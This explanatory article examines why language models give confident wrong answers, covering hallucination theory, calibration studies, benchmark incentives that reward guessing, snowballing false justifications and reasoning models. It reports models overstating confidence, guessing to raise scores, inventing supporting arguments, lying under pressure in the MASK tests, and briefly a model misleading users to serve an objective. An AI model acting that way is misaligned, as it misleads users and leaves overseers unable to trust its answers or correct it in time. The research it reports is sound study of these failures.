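# Why AI systems reach confident but wrong conclusions quickly, and whether the speed of their errors is a safety concern

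## What do confidence, error and speed mean for an AI system?

A language model is an AI system that produces text, and its wrong answers often look exactly like its right ones. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew the date (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

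Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. A model can produce one in seconds, usually with no sign of doubt. If the model also controls software or places orders, it can act on the mistake before anyone reads it. Some people conclude from such errors that AI systems are fast but poor reasoners, and so not a serious danger (the "merely fast" view). Others reply that speed and scale are what turn ordinary mistakes into disasters. The dispute depends on why confident errors occur and whether their speed matters to safety. Neither question can be answered clearly until the different meanings of "confidence" and "fast" are separated.

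### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a whole word or a fragment of one. The name DEEPSEEK, in an example from Kalai and colleagues, reaches the model as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the text so far, the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

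P(token *i*) = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces the answer.

Suppose a model spreads its probabilities for an obscure birthday over many dates, and the most likely date gets only 3%. The model still gives a single date, sampled from those probabilities, and the text looks the same as it would if that date had a probability of 99%. Sampling again can produce a different date, which is the most likely reason DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays.

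The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to reduce its mistakes. For a language model, that means giving more probability to the text that comes next in each example. The result is a "base model", which continues text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into a usable assistant by training it further on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the result. Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to both stages, citing the statistics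 of pretraining and later tests that reward guessing.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they give a final answer. An agent is a model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so some of the tokens it produces trigger actions.

### Three senses of confidence

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its answer. Researchers measure it in three ways, which can give different results for the same answer.

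**Internal probability** is the probability that the model's computation assigns to an answer. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes the model's scores for the tokens A, B, C and D and rescales them to add up to one. Free-form answers are harder to measure because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew five responses to each free-form question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated wide variation in meaning as a sign of low confidence. By this measure, three different birthdays in three attempts suggest a low internal probability for each.

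**Stated confidence** is the certainty a model expresses about its answer in its output, as a number ("95%") or a hedge ("probably"). The model generates these words token by token like any others, and the procedure doesn't force them to match the internal probability.

**Confidence shown by acting** is the choice to answer, or to carry out a step, without a check. Its opposite is abstention, such as saying "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 was told to answer only if it knew, so every date it gave amounted to a claim to know. In the same reply, its internal confidence was low and its confidence shown by acting was high.

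The mismatch is common. Zhang and colleagues compared internal probabilities with self-ratings from 0 to 10 in 30 openly available models. The average correlation between the two on individual questions was 0.135, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was higher, at 0.48, for averages over whole tasks, but that is little help to a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Part of the problem is that models often give nearly the same high rating to everything after post-training.

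Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, took all three readings on the same answers. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Kumaran then showed the model its answer and let it choose between sending it to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In four models without a chain of thought, internal probability scored 0.62 to 0.80, while confidence stated on a scale of verbal labels scored 0.53 to 0.65. In nearly every comparison, the stated ratings were better at predicting whether the model would later choose to send its answer than whether the answer was right.

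A model may also state doubt without acting on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence *c* can expect *c* − λ(1 − *c*) points from answering, so it should answer only if *c* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% at penalties of 10 or more. It should have abstained on most questions, but its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. A simple program that applied the threshold to the same stated confidence would have raised the model's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero.

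Models can abstain, however. The ones Kumaran tested abstained on 6% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. The two studies used different models, but they also used different procedures. Kumaran asked for the decision in a separate step after the answer, while Wang and colleagues offered answering and abstaining together. How often a model abstains when its confidence is low probably depends a good deal on whether somebody builds in that separate step.

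### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A single answer is either right or wrong, so measuring calibration takes many answers. Researchers sort them into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy.

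*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points. The bands in the table below are invented, but the totals match those averages.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (confidence minus accuracy) |
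|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 7 | 70% | −10 points |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% | +15 points |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | +10 points |
| 100% | 30 | 27 | 90% | +10 points |
| **All (average 88%)** | **100** | **79** | **79%** | **+9 points** |

The lowest band is underconfident, which cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere, so many studies also report the expected calibration error. This is the average size of the gap across bands, regardless of sign, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Here it is (10 × 10 + 20 × 15 + 40 × 10 + 30 × 10) / 100, or 11 points.

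Of the 21 wrong answers in the table, 11 had a stated confidence of 90% or more. Better calibration would not eliminate these confident errors. If the 90% band were perfectly calibrated, 4 of its 40 answers would still be wrong, and a user could not tell which 4 from the stated confidence. A model could even assign 79% confidence to every answer in the table and be perfectly calibrated overall, but a user could not use that number to sort good answers from bad. Calibration therefore differs from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which Kumaran measured, and a system that has to decide when to stop and ask needs both.

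Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. In one test, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then checked the guesses against actuarial tables. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The 9-point average therefore reflects the mix of questions as well as the models, which were mostly released in 2024 and 2025.

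Training also affects calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, and they note that later training can make calibration worse. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence was less well calibrated in post-trained models than in base models, with expected calibration errors of 0.287 and 0.191. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that disagree on whether internal or stated confidence is better calibrated, and shows that the result can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical. A claim that a model "is overconfident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence was measured and on what questions.

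### Error, wrong aim and lie

An AI system can make the same false claim for different reasons. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user a food supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have learned that the evidence is mixed but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may mislead the user to serve an objective, such as keeping them engaged. Better training signals and calibration can reduce errors that are side effects of training, but a model that misleads in pursuit of an objective calls for limits on the objective itself.

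*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests part of this distinction. It defines an inaccuracy as a false belief, and a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is made to get somebody to accept it. A model's "belief" is the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, which the researchers compared with its answer about the same fact when pressured to say something false. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). DeepSeek-V3's birthdays would count as neither a lie nor, strictly, an inaccuracy, because the dates varied from one attempt to the next, which the test records as "no belief". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that honesty has no workable definition where researchers have no insight into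 what a model assesses as true.

A wrong aim differs from a mistake because a system can have its facts right and still work towards something its developers did not intend. To look for this difference, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run the same task many times and split the error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes, as when a model gives three different dates for one person's birthday. Steady pursuit of a wrong goal shows up as bias, while failures with high variance look more like industrial accidents. Bias alone does not prove a wrong aim, because a model that had picked up one false date in training would repeat it just as steadily. The "merely fast" view is about mistakes, and we can conclude little about systems with wrong aims from evidence about mistakes.

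### Three kinds of speed

Most discussion of fast AI is about the **time to one answer**. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a comparison of more than 250 models, reports the wait for the first token and the time per task. An undated snapshot in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* lists Mercury 2 as the fastest model, at 939 tokens a second, and gives the shortest delay before a reply as 0.35 seconds. The models with the highest intelligence scores held neither record, but the stronger models are getting faster too. Begeek's *OpenAI passe la vitesse max avec Ultrafast pour GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered a few customers a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed.

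The **decision rate** is the number of decisions or actions a system completes in a given time. It depends on how people deploy a model as well as on how quickly the model runs. If a model takes a minute per decision and a company runs 1,000 copies at once, the system makes 1,000 decisions a minute. Even a very fast model makes only two decisions a day if its one user consults it twice a day.

The safety risk from an AI system's speed depends on its correction time, the time from its first wrong action until someone or something stops it. If a supervisor needs five minutes to notice a fault, an agent that acts once an hour will probably have done nothing further by then. One that acts ten times a second will have taken 3,000 more actions, and the harm depends on how many of them were wrong and whether anyone can undo them. When a chatbot gives a wrong birthday, nothing follows from the error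 until the reader acts on it, and the reader can wait as long as they like. Agents remove that pause, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they pose heightened risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage.

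## Why do AI systems state wrong answers with confidence?

Language models rarely misspell words but readily invent birthdays. Kalai and colleagues explain the difference using pet photographs. With enough pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to tell the animals apart, because cats share features that dogs lack. No algorithm could learn to label the pictures with the pets' birthdays, because nothing in a photograph reveals the date. Spelling errors disappear with more training because spelling also has patterns, whereas a birthday that appears in a single obituary fits no pattern.

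This accounts for errors that arise in pretraining, but post-training could still teach a model to say "I don't know", so their explanation has a second part. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) kept both parts in the version that *Nature* published that May, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### How pretraining produces false statements

The mathematics starts from a yes-or-no task that Kalai and colleagues call the "Is-It-Valid" problem. Every plausible string of text on some subject belongs either to a set of valid strings, V, or to a set of errors, E. The task is to label each string in a test as valid or not. Half the test strings are valid, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every string. A string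 counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

The main result links the model's performance on this test to the share of false strings it produces when it generates text:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

To prove this, suppose the model wrongly accepts a fraction *a* of the errors. Each of these strings has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least *a* of the model's output. Suppose the model also wrongly rejects valid strings that make up a fraction *b* of the training text. A calibrated model gives strings below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training text, so they make up about *b* of its output. At most |V|/|E| of that output is valid, because there are at most |V| valid strings below the threshold and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest is false,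 so the error rate is at least *a* + *b*, minus the corrections. Half the test items are valid and half are errors, so *a* + *b* is twice the misclassification rate.

The correction δ is the model's miscalibration at the threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. The training loss is the average of −log(probability) over the training text. If a model gave its likelier strings too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so training pushes the model to reduce the excess. The other correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier does little better than guessing, so its misclassification rate is close to one half and the bound puts the error rate close to 100%.

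Few subjects are that hard to learn, because training text contains many birthdays, and Einstein's appears many times. To estimate how much is missing, Kalai and colleagues use the **singleton rate**, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many never appear.

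For random facts and *N* training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections lower this bound more when there is less data. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 18.9% with a billion examples but only 7.7% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient, calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

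The theorem assumes that all the training text is true, that each fact is random and independent of the others, and that there is only one way to write each answer. It also assumes that users' questions come from the same mix as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training data contain falsehoods, facts can be worded in several ways, or users ask a different mix of questions. But many real facts are partly predictable, which can let a model make fewer errors than the theorem's minimum. For example, a person's surname may hint at their nationality.

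Models also make mistakes on subjects that do have patterns. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because it uses only "out of" to make the prediction. If "he" and "she" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar weakness when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it gave 2 or 3, probably in part because it receives the word as tokens, not letters. Falsehoods in the training text also cause errors. A model may repeat a popular misconception and assign it high probability because many people have written it down.

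A calibrated base model may assign only a few per cent probability to any one date being a person's birthday, so its probabilities don't explain why it states a date confidently. The confident tone probably comes from the training text, since people who write down a birthday seldom add "probably". The model imitates that phrasing even when it hasn't learned the date.

### Why hallucination is avoidable

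Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what they cover and replied "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the bound, which implies only that a model without errors must have a large δ, meaning that its output does not match the statistics of its training text. Pretraining pushes a model towards that match, so we should expect errors in base models, but developers can change the model's behaviour afterwards.

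*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination, which bad incentives then amplify. Its disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text. A model can avoid false statements by saying less, but in practice this is limited by how many refusals users will tolerate.

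### Why guessing survives post-training

Developers often use post-training to reduce hallucinations, but they also want high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever that chance is above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

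Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions, "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Models with similar accuracy scores can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Kalai and colleagues point out that o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

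Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions. As in the test by Wang and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's confidence is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If a model is 30% sure, a guess now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so abstaining is better. The table gives the expected score from answering at other confidence levels.

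| Confidence in the answer | Accuracy only (no penalty) | *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Negative marking is an old practice, used in India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, and researchers had already built specialized hallucination tests with penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on to include the penalty and state it in their instructions. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model and a bold one make different trade-offs between missed answers and errors, and neither is best for every use.

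Access to a search engine reduces hallucinations but would not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a guess.

### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training can also distort the confidence a model needs to abstain well. Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B, and A is right 70% of the time given the available evidence. Let *q* be the probability the model gives to A. The average pretraining loss is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.7, the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning with one point for a right answer gives an average reward of 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. The reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty, although A is still wrong 30% of the time. Developers often limit this drift by adding a term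 that keeps the model close to its earlier version.

OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 were an early sign of the problem. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) looked for the cause in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each base model with its post-trained version on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but they also raised the expected calibration error by 15.8 points. The increase in error ranged from 5 points in the larger Llama model to 36 in the smaller Gemma model. Post-training was the main cause, since an average of 13.1 points of the increase remained when the researchers left out the chat format, the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's.

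The chat format also affected how confident the models were. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed them a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message. On MMLU, the models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average gap was 15.8 points for internal probabilities, 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for verbal ratings such as "very high". The gap was smaller on most measures in two other benchmarks, one on school mathematics and one on common misconceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points on MMLU.

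The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the assistant's reply, whether or not the model had chosen it. Only one option can be right, so confidence in the four should total 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked. When the options were in the user's message instead, the totals were still too high, at 135% to 243%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is good. This bias is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

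Most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models, and the gap varied widely between them. But if larger agents have the same bias, an agent that reviews its own last step will approve it too easily. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence rating reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Leng and colleagues, who studied reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during post-training. They found that these programs often favoured confident responses, whether or not the responses were correct. Training on these scores can therefore directly teach a model to sound confident.

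### Confidence far from the training data

Image classifiers made confident errors long before chatbots did, partly because of how they turn scores into probabilities. Many classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every class score changes linearly with the input. The outermost regions extend forever, and as an input moves further out in one direction, the gap between the two highest scores usually grows in proportion to the distance.

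Softmax converts that gap into confidence. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%. For an input ten times further out, the gap is about 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. In 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that, under a mild condition on the network's weights, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move further out in almost any direction. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs can therefore label a meaningless pattern a cat with almost 100% confidence. The proof concerns inputs arbitrarily far away, while real pixels have a maximum brightness, so it doesn't establish how confident a classifier will be about any particular odd photograph. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem in practice by also training networks to give low confidence to noise images.

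The proof doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a sentence can't be multiplied by ten. But softmax still forces the probabilities of the possible next tokens to add up to one, however strange the prompt is. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts among the causes of error and give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in the training text and which some models get wrong. Their argument that pretraining produces calibration applies only to text like the training text. Good calibration on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do in a situation its developers didn't foresee.

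### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge that counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering only in part. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

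hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A model with a rate of 50% can therefore get most of its answers right. If it gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 50%, but only 10 of its 90 answers are wrong.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort. Effort can affect the rate, since Carbon's was only 4% at medium effort.

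For four models, the published scores are enough to calculate how often a user would get a wrong answer. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so combining it with either accuracy or the hallucination rate gives the missing figures. The results below are approximate, and the last column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
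|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 79% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon gives the fewest wrong answers, but it answers only about half the questions. Artificial Analysis made the test difficult by removing questions that models could already answer reliably, so error rates in everyday use may be much lower.

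The test cannot tell a guess from a sincere mistake, because it grades the answer and not the model's confidence in it.

### Would better scoring be enough?

Companies compete on the same benchmarks, but their models' guessing rates range from 4% to 59%, which shows that developers' own choices matter a great deal. OpenAI cut its rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% on a revised set of questions where GPT-6 Astra had scored 50%. Restraint does not depend on size either, since the small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of just 8%. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that recognising one's limits can take much less computation than being right.

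At least one prominent leaderboard has begun to reward abstention. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and the avoidance of hallucination for 5%. Guessing can lower a model's score under these weights. For example, a model that got 580 of 1,000 questions right and 46 wrong, and declined 374, would be close to Gemini 4 Carbon's record. If it guessed on 100 of the questions it had declined and got 30 of them right, its accuracy would rise from 58% to 61%, which would add 0.3 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 11% to 30%, which would take away 0.9. This incentive covers only a small part of the index. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a test of difficult academic questions that gives credit only for right answers.

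It is too early to say whether the new index has changed how developers train their models, but researchers have tested whether models respond to incentives in their instructions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B abstained more when its instructions set a higher confidence threshold. With no stated threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By the scoring formula, that is the right policy if a wrong answer loses 0.6 points. So the model answers at lower confidence than most users would like, but it doesn't always guess, even though an accuracy-only test would reward doing so.

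GPT-5-nano responded less well to the penalties in Wang and colleagues' test. Instructions can also make a model too cautious. In a small test on older models, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated their hallucinations, but both models then declined to answer 10% of the questions they could have answered.

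These experiments changed the instructions given to finished models, but Kalai and colleagues' proposal is about what developers optimise for during training. A fair test would train two otherwise identical copies of a model, penalising wrong answers in only one. The SimpleQA comparison comes close, since gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini at similar accuracy, but the two models also differ in other ways.

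Even a perfect scoring rule would leave some confident errors. If the rule sets a confidence threshold of 75% for answering, a model that is 95% sure of a popular misconception will still state it. Raising the threshold to 99% would prevent that error but also many correct answers.

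## Why do the answers come so fast, and does more thinking time help?

A language model generates each token with one pass through a fixed stack of layers, so it does roughly the same amount of computation whether the token completes a nursery rhyme or answers a hard math question. If an answer begins with "Yes" or "No", the model has had only one pass to work out which is right, and nothing forces it to check before it starts answering. A quick reply therefore doesn't mean the question was easy for the model.

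### How one error leads to the next

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT then available 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Each question was about whether a number was prime, whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the answers began with "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT got 40% right and GPT-4 only 17%.

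Testing for primes and tracing routes both take a series of steps that depend on one another. If some standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer (the design behind most language models) can't solve large problems of this kind in a single pass. That explains why the models had to guess, but not why they did worse than chance. The right answer was "Yes" to every question about primes and "No" to all the others, so a model that leaned towards the wrong answer for either group would fail most of that group.

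The models then justified their guesses. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factors 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications in this way, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues called the pattern "snowballing". Training teaches a model to continue a text consistently, so once the text contains a wrong answer, the model often continues with a false argument for it.

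*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in long factual answers from open models. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be false if the one before it was false, by a factor of 1.08 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the connection strengths that training adjusts) and 1.71 in one with 8 billion. After a true claim, the chance that the next was false fell from 74% to 29% as the models grew. Even after a false claim, the larger model was wrong only about 50% of the time, less often than the smaller model was after a true one. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable therefore holds only in the narrow sense that one error raises their chance of another by a larger factor.

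Hard topics could explain some of this clustering, since they produce runs of errors anyway. To test this, Chakrabarti had a stronger model adjust the token probabilities after the first false claim, which cut later false claims by 35% to 74%. Some of the later errors were therefore avoidable, but this method requires a stronger model.

The weaker models gave little warning of these later errors. Their uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first false claim but halved within one token. A detector that measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning gave later errors scores about 30% lower than first errors. Internal confidence is therefore a poorer guide once a model has made its first error.

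The first error can be avoidable too. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 models with up to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the post-trained models' hallucinations, the right answer still had substantial probability when the model committed to a wrong one. This share rose with model size. The probability that post-trained models put on their first token also rose with size, while base models showed no such rise. This fits the way post-training pushes probabilities towards certainty.

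### What reasoning models gain

Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Each token in the chain takes another pass through the model's layers, so a model that writes 400 tokens of reasoning makes about 400 passes before it starts its answer. Later passes can use the intermediate results already written in the chain.

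The letter-counting question from Kalai and colleagues shows the benefit. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, counts letters reliably. R1 spells the word out, so the split into tokens no longer matters, and then checks each letter in turn. In the paper's excerpt, R1 drops one of the Es, which does not affect the number of Ds.

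Even the models of 2023 improved when prompted to think step by step. They then answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures involved snowballing, because a false intermediate step can cause errors in later steps just as a false answer can.

Reasoning takes time, though often not much by human standards. A reasoning chain of 8,000 tokens takes about 11 seconds at 750 tokens a second, and about two and a half minutes at 54 tokens a second.

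### Is a reasoning model's confidence more reliable?

Reasoning could also lead a model to report low confidence when its answer is likely to be wrong. The test in which Michael and colleagues had models guess ages at death supports this idea. They compared five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) with six others (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability of being right averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

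| Ages at death | Average stated confidence | Average true probability | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 12.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 3.1 points |
| All six plain models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 15.0 points |
| All five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 3.7 points |

The two groups guessed about equally well, so the gap is in their confidence. Overconfidence also rose more with difficulty in the plain models, by about 7 points for every 10-point fall in the best achievable probability, compared with 2 points in the reasoning models.

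The plain group includes some small and older models, which exaggerates the contrast, but the DeepSeek pair shows a similar gap. The task also suits reasoning, because a model that has learned mortality statistics can calculate the probability it must state. All the models had instructions to reason step by step, so the reasoning models' advantage probably comes from training to reason and not just from writing out steps.

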